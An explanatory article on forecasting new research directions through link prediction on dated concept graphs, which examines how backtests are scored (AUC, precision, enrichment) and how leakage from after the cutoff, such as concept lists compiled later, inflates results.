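# Testing machine forecasts of research directions for hidden leakage

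## What these forecasts are and how they are scored

Research forecasting means predicting which topics scientists will take up next, usually with a computer program that uses published papers. In the most common form, a topic is a pair of concepts, and the program ranks pairs that no paper has yet combined by how likely a paper is to combine them soon. Funders and researchers could use these rankings to look for research opportunities, and an AI system could use them to choose directions in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. How much anyone should trust the rankings depends on how their developers tested them, which was mostly against past research.

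### Swanson's inference

The idea goes back to Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 Swanson noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers, neither of which cited the other. One group dealt with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold, and a few of its papers reported that patients had unusually viscous blood. The other dealt with dietary fish oil, which makes blood less viscous. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody seemed to have suggested in print. *EpiphaNet*, an article on a search tool of that name, describes how Swanson went from Raynaud's to reports about the blood, and then to papers about the same blood factors whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.

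Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, set out the general pattern. One literature establishes that A influences B, and a second establishes that B influences C. If no paper connects A with C, "A may influence C" is a hypothesis that follows from published work but that no one has stated. Here A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, call the search open discovery when it starts from one end and looks for the other, and closed discovery when it fixes both ends and looks for the B terms between them.

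Swanson and Smalheiser claimed only that the chain draws attention to a link between A and C that may be worth investigating, not that it proves A affects C. They called a link "new" if they found no printed evidence of it, so somebody may well have thought of it already and not published.

Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College gave 32 patients with Raynaud's phenomenon either fish oil or olive oil and measured how long they could keep their fingers in the cold before an attack. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time to an attack in the fish-oil group rose from about 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, benefited, but those with secondary Raynaud's did not. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related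 Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his whole approach of connecting separate literatures. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, includes Swanson's inference about fish oil in the history of machine discovery, although Swanson made it by reading titles himself.

One success is weak evidence for a method. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports where Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's falls when a program ranks candidates by how many intermediate terms they share with Raynaud's. Fish oil comes 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson later connected with migraine in the same way, comes 166th on the migraine list. Someone working down the Raynaud's list would have met a thousand other suggestions before fish oil, and Swanson's success doesn't show how many of those were any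 good. Finding out requires a procedure that also counts the misses.

### From inference to prediction task

That procedure grew out of a different way of storing the literature, as a network. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) modelled biomedical knowledge this way, using millions of articles published over 30 years. The nodes were the names of biomolecules, and an edge joined two nodes when a title or abstract mentioned both. A network of this kind with a date on every edge is called a concept graph. Swanson's pattern appears in a concept graph as two nodes, A and C, that have no edge between them but are both connected to B.

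Researchers can also use a dated graph to predict which edges will appear next. This task, called link prediction, involves ranking the unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked. Biomedical researchers applied it to concept networks fairly early. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* did so in 2012, and *Link prediction in a MeSH co-occurrence network* (Kastrin, Rindflesch and Hristovski, 2014) used the subject headings that indexers assign to medical papers.

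Krenn and Zeilinger (2019), in *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks*, brought the method to quantum physics. They collected concepts from the indices of 13 textbooks, from Wikipedia titles and from an automatic search for key phrases in about 100,000 articles. The resulting graph had 6,368 concepts and more than 1.7 million edges, drawn from 750,000 papers. For each unlinked pair they computed 17 numbers, among them:

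- the degree of each concept, meaning how many other concepts it already has an edge to;
- how many papers mention each concept;
- how far the two concepts' neighbours overlap;
- how many short paths run between them, now and in the two previous years.

A small neural network then learned which values tended to precede a link. In one round, it trained on the 2002 graph, with the links that had formed by 2007 as the right answers. Krenn and Zeilinger then gave it the 2007 graph and compared its ranking with the links that had formed by 2012.

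One of their examples illustrates a hit. In 2012 "interaction-free measurement" had 135 neighbours and "Leggett-Garg inequality" had 141, their overlap score was 0.228, and no paper in the data had mentioned both terms. A 2014 paper mentioned both and received about 100 citations within four years.

The task needs exact rules about dates. Wang, Sun and Guo (2026), in *SCoR*, a benchmark built on computer-vision papers, write them down. Let $t$ be the cutoff, the date after which the forecaster is supposed to know nothing, and let $\Delta$ be the horizon, the time between the cutoff and the date of scoring. Let $\tau(u,v)$ be the date of the first paper that mentions both $u$ and $v$. The candidates are the pairs whose two concepts both appear in the literature by $t$ but for which $\tau(u,v) > t$. A candidate is a hit if

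$$t < \tau(u,v) \le t + \Delta$$

and a miss otherwise. A miss can therefore still come true the day after scoring. Pairs that already have an edge drop out altogether. *FOS* (2025), a benchmark for links between scientific subfields, calls a fresh appearance of an old pair a recurrent link and a first appearance an emerging one. Forecasts of new directions concern the emerging links.

A backtest uses a cutoff in the past, so the outcomes already exist. In a prospective test, the forecaster fixes the ranking before any outcomes exist, then waits for them.

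### A ranking scored by hand

This example uses an invented literature with six concepts: fish oil, blood viscosity, platelet aggregation (the clumping of blood cells that starts a clot), Raynaud's, aspirin and migraine. The cutoff is the end of 1985, by which time papers have joined seven pairs of concepts. Fish oil and Raynaud's each have edges to viscosity and platelet aggregation. The other three edges join viscosity to platelet aggregation, platelet aggregation to aspirin, and aspirin to migraine.

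Six concepts make 15 pairs, of which eight are unlinked. We can rank these eight by two simple scores. The number of common neighbours applies Swanson's pattern by counting the B terms a pair shares. The summed degree ignores B terms and measures only how well connected the two concepts are. Platelet aggregation has degree 4, viscosity has 3, migraine has 1, and the other three concepts have 2 each. Suppose that, with a horizon of five years, two of the eight pairs are hits.

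| Unlinked pair at the end of 1985 | Common neighbours | Summed degree | Linked by the end of 1990? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil, Raynaud's | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Platelet aggregation, migraine | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Viscosity, aspirin | 1 | 5 | No |
| Fish oil, aspirin | 1 | 4 | No |
| Raynaud's, aspirin | 1 | 4 | No |
| Viscosity, migraine | 0 | 4 | No |
| Fish oil, migraine | 0 | 3 | No |
| Raynaud's, migraine | 0 | 3 | No |

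The usual measure for such a ranking is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two hits and six misses here make 12 comparisons. In the ranking by common neighbours, fish oil and Raynaud's ranks above all six misses. Platelet aggregation and migraine ranks above three and ties with three, which makes 4.5. The AUC is 10.5/12, or 0.875. In the ranking by summed degree, the same two pairs score 3.5 and 5.5, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. For comparison, Krenn and Zeilinger's neural network reached 0.85 on the links of 2017, but they scored it only on pairs that shared less than 20% of their neighbours, to exclude near-synonyms.

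A person with time to follow up three suggestions cares less about the whole list than about the top of it. Precision at 3 is the share of the three highest-ranked pairs that became linked (on real graphs the customary figure is precision at 100). If each score breaks the other's ties, both put the same three pairs on top, the first three rows of the table, and two of these were hits. Precision at 3 is 67% either way. So the two methods differ clearly in AUC and give that person exactly the same advice. (Breaking the ties first would raise the AUCs to 0.96 and 0.88.)

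How good a precision of 67% is depends on how well picking pairs at random would do. Random picks would, on average, match the base rate, which is the share of all candidate pairs that become linked within the horizon. Here that is two in eight, or 25%. Enrichment is precision divided by the base rate, in this case 67/25, or about 2.7.

Both AUC and enrichment depend on which candidate pairs the tester includes. If the tester adds nine obscure concepts to the toy graph, each mentioned in some paper but never together with another concept, this creates 90 new candidate pairs with no common neighbours. If nobody ever links any of these pairs, the base rate drops to 2%. The AUC for common neighbours then rises from 0.875 to 0.99 and enrichment from 2.7 to about 33, even though the top three pairs are unchanged and one of them is still wrong.

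Real graphs resemble the padded version more than the small one. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, which introduced the Science4Cast benchmark, put the share of newly connected pairs at about 1–3%. The share is lower still in Wang and colleagues' data. Their best model for predicting when two concepts will enter into a definite scientific relation had an AUC of 0.95 but an average precision (the precision at the rank of each true link, averaged over the true links) of about 0.004. These figures are compatible because true links are so rare. The graph has 270,687 concepts and only 615,036 such relations in all, so the base rate must be far below one in ten thousand. An average precision of 0.004 is therefore much better than chance, but it also means that hits are sparse over most of the ranking, which the AUC alone would not show.

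Sui, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics*, ranked about 2.05 million pairs that were unlinked at a December 2019 cutoff, each joining a method to a problem or an object of study. Of the top 100, 72% became linked within 24 months. The base rate was 1.75%, so the enrichment was 41. A standard score based on shared neighbours, which is a fairer baseline than random choice, reached 23%, an enrichment of about 13. Enrichment also depends on the horizon. By March 2026 the model's precision had risen to 91%, but the base rate had risen faster, to 5.47%, so enrichment had fallen to about 17.

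These calculations assume that the forecaster had no access to the future and that the hits were new. Leakage is any route by which information from after the cutoff reaches the forecaster or shapes the test. For example, if someone had drawn up the six toy concepts in 1995 and included migraine because papers on platelets and migraine had multiplied since the cutoff, the list would already have contained part of the answer. Missing literature is earlier work that the database or search misses, so that an old link looks new. When Sui and colleagues allowed only pairs that no earlier paper had mentioned together under any variant of their names, precision at 100 fell from 72% to 50%, though those pairs may also be harder to forecast.

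### Attention, impact and worth

Even when a backtest is free of both faults and the precision is high, saying that the forecaster predicted "good research directions" combines three separate claims: that scientists will study the pair, that others will cite the resulting work, and that the work is worth doing.

A link in a concept graph is weak evidence about researchers' attention because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it records only that two concepts appeared together. In their examples, a paper that combines optical flow, a way of tracking motion in video, with a model that handles both images and text produces a link, but so does a paper that mentions two kinds of neural model without relating them.

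In *Bridging Concepts*, Shin and Whang (2026) look for currently unconnected pairs that will have high impact once someone connects them. This ranking problem differs from predicting which pairs will be connected, because many likely combinations produce papers that hardly anyone cites.

Worth is even further removed from what these forecasts are scored on, and there is some reason to think that it differs from attention. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical scientists tend to explore the neighbourhood of molecules that are already central. They argue that this probably serves careers and slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where more risk and less repetition would uncover the network faster. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* finds that scientists connect only a small part of the available facts, and that facts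 which start out close together in the citation network get connected sooner. It interprets this as path dependence rather than optimal choice. But the same article allows that many combinations may be absent from the literature because they led to negative results, in which case scientists' neglect of a pair would carry some information about its worth. Nobody can get that information from the graph, because a pair that failed in the laboratory looks the same there as a pair that nobody tried.

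Krenn and Zeilinger saw a related difficulty in their own system. They wrote that forecasting trends may be unable by itself to produce surprising ideas, because a surprising idea would not have been predictable. So when suggesting ideas, they looked for pairs with unusual network properties as well as pairs with high predicted scores.

A backtest of links directly tests only the claim about attention. It can show that a program predicts what scientists will do. If Rzhetsky and colleagues are right about what scientists do, a program that predicted it perfectly would score an AUC of 1 while directing its users to the heavily studied areas around the central molecules.

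## Backtests on concept graphs

The earliest tests of discovery programs checked whether the programs could repeat Swanson's findings. The tester gives the program only papers from before Swanson's 1986 article, enters "Raynaud's" and sees how high fish oil ranks among its suggestions. For migraine, the cutoff is 1988 and the right answer is magnesium. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes a 1996 study by Gordon and Lindsay as probably among the first to do this.

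Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, describe seven systems whose developers tested them this way, including their own, LitLinker. Srinivasan ran the most extensive test, in which a program called Manjal recovered five of Swanson's findings. Some other developers set an easier task, checking whether the program found the intermediate terms Swanson used, but not how easily it would find magnesium itself.

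Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt give several reasons why success on this test means little. A program can return thousands of suggestions for one disease, and the rank of magnesium gives no information about the rest. The developers know the answer in advance, so they can adjust the settings until magnesium rises to the top, and those settings may work badly for other diseases. If two programs both find magnesium, the test can't show which is better.

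The sample of Swanson's findings is also tiny. A program with a true success rate of 55% would get five out of five about once in 20 tries. On the two findings that developers use most, fish oil and magnesium, a program with a success rate of only 22% would get both right equally often. This arithmetic also treats Swanson's findings as a random sample of discoveries, but Moreau, Hardiman and colleagues (2024), in *Mining impactful discoveries from the biomedical literature*, point out that literature-based methods are already known to be good at finding discoveries like these. They also see a risk of leakage when developers design each new program to beat an older one on the same few examples.

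Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, compares the practice to drawing conclusions from a clinical study of a few patients. Moreau adds that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine, and wonders how much the two discoveries owed to personal motivation and how much to the method. Collecting more discoveries would partly help. *LION LBD*, an article on a search tool for cancer biology, describes a survey of journal articles from 2006 to 2016 that produced a still small, hand-picked set of 50 candidates, each a causal chain of three concepts.

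### Splitting the literature by date

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt also tested LitLinker without relying on famous discoveries. They picked ten diseases at random and ran the program on papers from before 2004. A suggested drug, gene or other chemical counted as correct if it first appeared with the disease in a paper between January 2004 and July 2006. Others can repeat this backtest on as many diseases as they like. The measured precision is a lower bound, because some suggestions counted as wrong may still be confirmed later.

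Moreau regards this as a great improvement but thinks it measures the wrong thing, because very few first co-occurrences are discoveries. In Medline, the main index of medical papers, "Ebolavirus" occurs with "professional burnout", and "Alzheimer's disease" with "elderly", and a program would get credit for predicting either. Moreau and colleagues propose keeping only the pairs whose mentions later surge, because they expect a real discovery to lead to many more papers. They drop pairs with fewer than 100 co-occurrences and concede that this could remove the rare, overlooked relations that a discovery program is most useful for finding.

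The large graph backtests all score plain co-occurrence, so they have this weakness too. But they cover tens or hundreds of thousands of outcomes, compared with two or five in the older tests.

### Science4Cast and the strength of popularity

Krenn and colleagues built the Science4Cast benchmark from 143,000 papers on AI and machine learning posted to arXiv between 1992 and 2020. A keyword program, with some cleaning by hand, extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts. The graph of these concepts has about 17.9 million distinct edges. In each test, the forecaster receives ten million unlinked pairs and ranks them by how likely they are to become linked within one, three or five years. In another version, the forecaster predicts which pairs will appear together in at least three papers. In the competition that opened the benchmark in 2021, entrants saw only the graph's structure,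 not the concept names.

The best methods reached an AUC of about 0.93 for predicting a first link and above 0.99 for a triple link. They used hand-designed measures of the network, such as degree and neighbourhood overlap, as inputs to a learning algorithm. Methods that learned their own measures did worse.

Two scores that involve no learning did surprisingly well. The summed degree of the two concepts, as in the six-concept example above, beat some of the trained models, though never the best. Krenn and colleagues describe the other score, the number of common neighbours, as consistently quite close to the best learned models.

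Stronger evidence that popularity is predictive comes from a different group, Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025), though they don't present it as such. In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, they built a concept graph of materials science. As a baseline for their own models, they adapted a neural network from Krenn and colleagues. For each pair of concepts, the network receives 20 numbers: the degree of each concept and the number of two-step paths leading out from it, in each of five successive years. These numbers describe how popular each concept is, how popular its neighbours are, and how both have changed. None of them compares the two concepts, so they don't show whether the pair has even one neighbour in common.

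Marwitz and colleagues then trained and scored this network on the three-year version of Science4Cast, where its AUC of 0.909 would have put it second in the competition. Chance is 0.5 and the best result was about 0.93, so popularity and its recent trend account for roughly 95% of the best model's margin over chance.

Ranking concept pairs by popularity would do well in a backtest even if authors chose the concepts in their abstracts at random, in proportion to each concept's popularity. Suppose 100,000 new papers appeared within the horizon. Two concepts that each occur in one abstract in 500 would appear together in 0.4 papers on average, with a 33% chance of appearing together at least once. For two concepts that each occur in one abstract in 5,000, the average would be 0.004 and the chance 0.4%.

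The same model suggests why triple links are so easy to predict. The chance of at least three meetings is about 0.8% for the popular pair and one in 94 million for the obscure pair. The popular pair is therefore more than 700,000 times as likely to form at least three links, compared with about 80 times as likely to form at least one. Krenn and colleagues checked for leakage, overfitting and duplicates, but they call the triple-link result "quasi-deterministic" and leave its cause open. Real authors don't choose concepts at random, so the model can't be the whole explanation, but reading more into the 0.99 requires showing that popularity doesn't already produce it.

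### From AUC to precision

Marwitz and colleagues also give the counts behind their AUC of 0.909, so readers can judge how useful the forecasts would be in practice. Of the ten million pairs, 49,548 became linked, a base rate of 0.5%, which is lower than the 1–3% that Krenn and colleagues state for the benchmark. The network gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 313,037 pairs, of which 25,614 were hits and 287,423 were false alarms. Precision was therefore 8.2%, or about 11 false alarms for every hit.

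To see how this fits with a high AUC, let $T$ be the share of true links that the network flags and $F$ the share of non-links that it flags by mistake. Here $T$ is 25,614 out of 49,548, or 51.7%, and $F$ is 287,423 out of 9,950,452, or 2.9%. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Even with a false-alarm rate of only 2.9%, false alarms far outnumber hits because there are 200 non-links for every link. If half of all pairs became linked, the same $T$ and $F$ would give a precision of 95%. At the 0.015% base rate that Marwitz and colleagues found in materials science, they would give 0.3%. The AUC would be the same in all three cases because it compares one link with one non-link at a time.

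Raising the threshold helps a lot. All the rows below come from the same ranking, so the AUC is 0.909 in each. Recall is the share of all true links that the network flags.

| Threshold | Pairs flagged | Hits | Precision | Recall | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 313,037 | 25,614 | 8.2% | 51.7% | 17 |
| 0.80 | 61,026 | 12,373 | 20.3% | 25.0% | 41 |
| 0.90 | 20,465 | 6,600 | 32.3% | 13.3% | 65 |
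| 0.95 | 5,765 | 2,814 | 48.8% | 5.7% | 99 |

Almost half of the pairs in the last row became linked, a strong result given the base rate of 0.5%, but one that can't be inferred from the AUC. If a program put 90% of the pairs, none of which became linked, at the bottom of its list and ordered the remaining million at random, its AUC would be about 0.95, higher than the network's in the table. Its precision would be only 5% even at the top of the list, so about five of its first 100 suggestions would be correct.

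As with the obscure concepts added to the toy graph, a high AUC on rare events mainly shows that a program can tell plausible pairs from hopeless ones. Someone choosing a research topic has usually ruled out the hopeless pairs already and needs help choosing among the plausible ones.

Precision at a fixed rank depends on how many pairs are ranked, and testers usually rank only a sample. The 64,719 concepts in Science4Cast make about 2.1 billion pairs, of which the benchmark uses ten million. If these are representative, the 5,765 pairs above the highest threshold correspond to about 1.2 million in the whole graph. The best 100 of those would probably have a higher precision than 48.8%. A precision at 100 from a sample therefore isn't comparable with one from a complete list, like the 72% in the power-engineering study.

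### Pairs with no common neighbour

The backtest that Marwitz and colleagues ran on their own field has an even lower base rate. They used 221,000 abstracts and had a language model, Llama 2, extract the concepts, which gave a graph of about 137,000 concepts and 13 million edges. They trained their models on the links of 2017–2019. For the test they set the cutoff at the end of 2019, drew two million unlinked pairs at random and looked at the next three years. Only 307 pairs became linked, which is 0.015%. (For the training period they give a rate of 0.007%, but they seem to have counted each possible pair twice: 137,000 concepts make about 9.4 billion pairs, not 18.7 billion. Corrected, the rate is about 0.014%.)

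The popularity network had an AUC of 0.911 here, and their best model reached 0.943. That model averages the scores of two networks, one that also learns from the structure around each concept and one that uses the concepts' meaning. The meaning comes from MatSciBERT, a language model for materials science, which turns each concept into a list of numbers so that related concepts have similar lists.

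At a threshold of 0.5, the best model found 253 of the 307 links and raised 165,214 false alarms. Its precision was 0.15%, ten times the base rate. Marwitz and colleagues chose to accept many false alarms so that the model would miss few good ideas. They therefore filled 30% of each training batch with true links, and they leave human experts to sort the suggestions. They did not tune the threshold because they wanted a ranking rather than a yes-or-no answer.

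The models' scores aren't probabilities. Marwitz and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.044 for the best model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving every pair in the test set a probability of zero would score 0.00015. A user who took a score of 0.6 for a pair to mean a 60% chance would be badly misled.

Of the 307 new links, 290 joined concepts that already had a common neighbour, although only 43% of the candidate pairs did. Ranking the pairs by distance alone, with those that share a neighbour first, would give an AUC of 0.76. A common neighbour is weak evidence of a scientific connection in this graph, because "mechanical property" and "x-ray diffraction" have edges to most of the other concepts.

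The other 17 links joined concepts that were three steps apart. In the version that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Marwitz and colleagues give separate AUCs for the two groups:

| Model | All pairs | Common neighbour | Three steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity network | 0.911 | 0.879 | 0.671 |
| Meaning only | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.826 |
| Best combination | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.839 |

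Popularity is a much weaker predictor for the distant pairs, which Marwitz and colleagues consider the most promising source of unobvious directions. The network that uses only meaning performs only slightly worse on them. At a threshold of 0.5, the popularity network found one of the 17 distant links, while the meaning network found six, though with more than 4,000 false alarms per hit. Seventeen links are too few to measure the gap precisely, since each one changes recall by six percentage points. Still, this is evidence that a program can learn something about future links beyond which topics are popular. The gap is hard to see in the overall AUC because 94% of the links were in the group where popularity already predicts well.

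### What counts as a miss

An AUC also depends on which non-links the tester chooses for comparison. *FOS*, the benchmark for links between scientific subfields, tested models on one non-link for every link. Its full graph covers 65,027 subfields from 1827 to 2024, but the tests used only the 3,238 subfields in art and business. The models trained on links from 2002 to 2017 and were tested on 2022 to 2024.

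The testers chose these non-links in three ways. In the random setting, they replaced one subfield of a true link with a random one. In the historical setting, they used pairs that papers had joined during the training years but not in the year being forecast. In the inductive setting, they used pairs that first appeared during the test years but not in the year being forecast. A model called DyGFormer had the best AUC in the random setting, 0.934. It scored 0.739 in the inductive setting and 0.642 in the historical setting, where no other model did better.

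The benchmark also includes EdgeBank, a program that only remembers which pairs have already appeared together. Its AUC was 0.841 in the random setting but 0.469, slightly worse than chance, in the historical setting, where the non-links are also pairs it remembers. So most of the apparent forecasting skill in the random setting can be achieved by remembering past pairs.

Memory works because only 11% of the links in the test years were new. These scores therefore mainly measure prediction of recurrent links and provide little evidence about new directions. The one-to-one ratio also inflates precision. DyGFormer's average precision in the random setting was 0.92, while the best model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which keeps links rare, scored about 0.004.

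*FOS* lists some confident forecasts that first came true in 2025, and they illustrate Moreau's complaint well. DyGFormer scored the pair "fake news" and "studio" at 0.964. The paper that linked them describes a collection of Kazakh and Russian fake news that its authors labelled with a program called Label Studio. A paper on the American capital market linked "market intelligence" with "capital (architecture)", and a review of a book called *Chekhov's Cosmos* linked "cosmos (plant)" with "Russian federation". The automatic tagging had confused the capital market with the top of a column and the book title with a flower, but the backtest still counts all these forecasts as hits.

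### Forecasting citations

The first results for predicting which concept pairs will have an impact look as good as those for predicting which pairs will be linked, even though impact should be harder to predict. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) builds a graph of 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics. The edges come from 21 million papers, and each edge records the citations of all the papers that mention both concepts.

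Gu and Krenn trained a neural network to predict which pairs of concepts unlinked in 2016 would collect at least a given number of citations by 2019. Its inputs were 141 measures of each pair's position in the concept graph and past citations. They then tested it on ten million pairs that were unlinked in 2019, using 2022 citation data. The AUC was above 0.9 for most citation thresholds and 0.948 for the threshold of 100 citations. The top-ranked pairs collected over a thousand times as many citations as the average pair.

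A pair that no paper mentions has no citations, and the great majority of the ten million pairs stayed unlinked. Nearly every comparison behind the AUC of 0.948 is therefore between a highly cited pair and one that nobody studied. A program that could predict links but not impact would do well. A network given only one of the 141 measures, the share of the less connected concept's neighbours that the other concept also has, reached 0.888. The three weakest measures were all citation counts, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53 when used alone.

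To address this problem, Gu and Krenn took only pairs that became linked within three years and had a network separate those with at most five citations from those with at least 100. The AUC was just above 0.7 on held-out pairs from the training period. It was about 0.67 on the later data, which means the network would rank a highly cited pair above a rarely cited one about two times out of three.

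A score of 0.67 is better than chance and shows some ability to predict impact separately from links, but how much is hard to say. The test leaves out pairs with 6 to 99 citations, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart. Because an edge adds up the citations of every paper that mentions both concepts, a pair can reach 100 citations with one important paper or with 50 rarely cited ones. A network that predicted only the number of papers would therefore get part of the way from chance to 0.67.

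Other comparisons in the same study suggest that the choice of model matters little. Gu and Krenn tried a plain neural network, a transformer (the architecture behind language models) and two methods based on decision trees, over horizons of one to five years. They report AUCs above 0.9 for these tasks, with lower values when they applied models to longer horizons than they had trained them on. A network trained to recognise pairs with at least 10 citations was slightly better at finding pairs with at least 50 than a network trained for 50. Gu and Krenn suggest that it benefited from having more examples. The result would also make sense if both networks were learning much the same thing, namely which pairs many people will write about.

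Finally, Gu and Krenn trained the network on the outcomes of 2022 and applied it to all the roughly 694 million pairs still unlinked in January 2023. The pair with the highest predicted impact was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call "a very high-risk bet". Both topics are heavily studied and cited, and a paper that mentions both would not be surprising, but the pair doesn't tell a researcher what to investigate. They recommend restricting the list to the interests of particular scientists for practical use. For a quantum optics group and a biophysicist, this produced "microfluidic channel" with "Kerr resonator", a device that uses light trapped in a ring or cavity. They also suggest looking for pairs with high predicted impact whose concepts are not yet prominent, which amounts to correcting for popularity by hand.

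### Forecasts for materials

Two studies forecast whether scientists will study a given material for a given property, a more definite question than whether they will connect two arbitrary concepts. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a model on about 3.3 million abstracts to place words that occur in similar contexts close together. They ranked materials by how close the model placed their names to "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. For a series of cutoffs from 2001 onwards, they took the 50 highest-ranked materials that no abstract had yet connected with the property. On average, these were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

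Many random materials are obviously unsuitable, though, so Tshitoyan and colleagues also compared their list with more sensible candidates. These were random materials with a calculated band gap, a minimal sign of being a semiconductor. The advantage fell from eight times to three. A threefold advantage over candidates that a specialist might consider is more useful than an AUC because it leaves out much of the credit for rejecting hopeless cases.

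*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) added scientists to the graph. It connects materials and properties to the researchers who have written about them, so a material and a property are close if the same people, or their collaborators, know about both. This improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over models that used only the content of papers. The gain was largest where there was little literature.

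The size of that improvement fits the rest of the evidence. How predictable a link is depends largely on who is in a position to make it, which has no obvious connection with whether the link is worth making. Sourati and Evans therefore reversed the preference, so that the model looked for plausible combinations that no existing group of scientists was likely to reach soon. A backtest with a horizon of a few years would count nearly all of these "alien" hypotheses as misses, including any that were right, so Sourati and Evans had to judge them by other means, such as calculations from physical theory.

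## How information from the future enters a backtest

A backtest score means little if the forecaster had information from after the cutoff. This is hard to rule out because the tester already has the later papers and must keep them out of every file and every decision. Deleting the later edges from the graph isn't enough, because the list of concepts, the training examples, the program's settings and the text of the papers can still reflect what happened later.

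### A concept list from the wrong year

Concept-list leakage occurs when a tester extracts the list of concepts for a concept graph from the whole collection of papers, including those published after the cutoff. This is the easy way to get a list, but some concepts are then on it only because later papers used them. They have no edges in the graph at the cutoff, but their presence in the graph reveals that someone will write about them.

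An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 concepts were in use at the cutoff and the list contains another 100 that only later papers use. Papers had already linked 9,500 of the 499,500 pairs among the first 1,000, which leaves 490,000 candidates. Pairs that include an unused concept add 104,950 more. Suppose also that 0.2% of the first group and 1% of the second become linked within the horizon. Each unused concept then gains about ten new links, which could come from three abstracts that each mention it with four other concepts.

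| Candidate pairs | Number | Become linked | Stay unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts in use at the cutoff | 490,000 | 980 | 489,020 |
| At least one unused concept | 104,950 | 1,050 | 103,900 |

Now take a rule that flags every pair with an unused concept and does nothing else. It catches 1,050 of the 2,030 links, so $T$, the share of links it flags, is 51.7%. It also flags 103,900 of the 592,920 non-links, so $F$ is 17.5%. When a score has only two values, counting ties as half gives

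$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{T - F}{2} = 0.67.$$

The rule contains no information about science, and on a list drawn up at the cutoff it would flag nothing and have an AUC of 0.5. A learned model could exploit the leak further to raise its score, for instance by pairing unused concepts with popular ones. The same leak would lower the score of a simple baseline that ranks pairs by common neighbours, because an unused concept has no neighbours and all its pairs would rank at the bottom.

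Deleting the unused concepts does not fully solve the problem. To get rid of junk phrases, testers usually keep only concepts that appear in some minimum number of papers. If the minimum is nine and they count over the whole collection, a concept with two papers at the cutoff date stays on the list only if at least seven more followed. A program can then learn that rare concepts tend to take off, only because the tester has removed most of those that didn't.

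A backtest can avoid this leak by extracting the concepts and applying the minimum using only papers from before the cutoff, but it then leaves out new concepts. Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, used a forecast of thermoelectric materials with a cutoff at the start of 2001 and candidates from papers of 1996–2000. By 2018, abstracts had newly connected 3,720 materials with thermoelectricity, but only 828 were among the candidates, so the forecaster could not have named the other 78%. A candidate list drawn up in 2018 would have hidden this limit of forecasting from a graph.

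### Two published concept lists

Both Science4Cast and the citation forecasts of Gu and Krenn use lists made after the cutoff. Krenn and colleagues took the Science4Cast concepts from all the papers in their dataset up to 2020, although the tests have cutoffs one, three and five years before the outcomes. They also report that the monthly number of AI papers doubled about every 23 months. At that rate, about two-thirds of the papers used for the list appeared after the three-year test's cutoff, and more than 80% appeared after the five-year test's cutoff.

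At least one team in the competition, HashBrown, noticed that the test included concepts that had not appeared in its training data, and described such a concept as "born in the future". The team gave these concepts the average measurements of concepts that had recently gained their first edge, which raised the AUC of all its models by about 0.02. This shows that the treatment of concepts without a history affects the score, but it does not measure the leak, because the models without the adjustment used the same list.

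The number of such concepts in the test depends on a setting that Krenn and colleagues call $c$. They write in their preprint that both concepts in a pair have a degree of at most $c$, and that the competition used $c=0$. Taken literally, this means that no concept in the competition had an edge at the cutoff, which can't be right. By 2019 only 1,247 concepts had no edges, which make fewer than 780,000 pairs, but the one-year test with $c=0$ needs ten million. The popularity network of Marwitz and colleagues also could not have reached an AUC of 0.909 if all its inputs had been zero.

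The numbers make sense if $c$ is a minimum. Then $c=0$ excludes no concepts, so the unused ones stay in the test, while $c=5$ and $c=25$ remove them. Comparing the versions still wouldn't isolate the leak, because a higher minimum also removes obscure concepts that were in use, along with many easily rejected pairs.

Krenn and colleagues say in a footnote that they ran numerous tests for leakage, but the footnote does not describe them. Searching the early graph for later edges, the natural test, would find nothing wrong, because the problem is in the choice of nodes.

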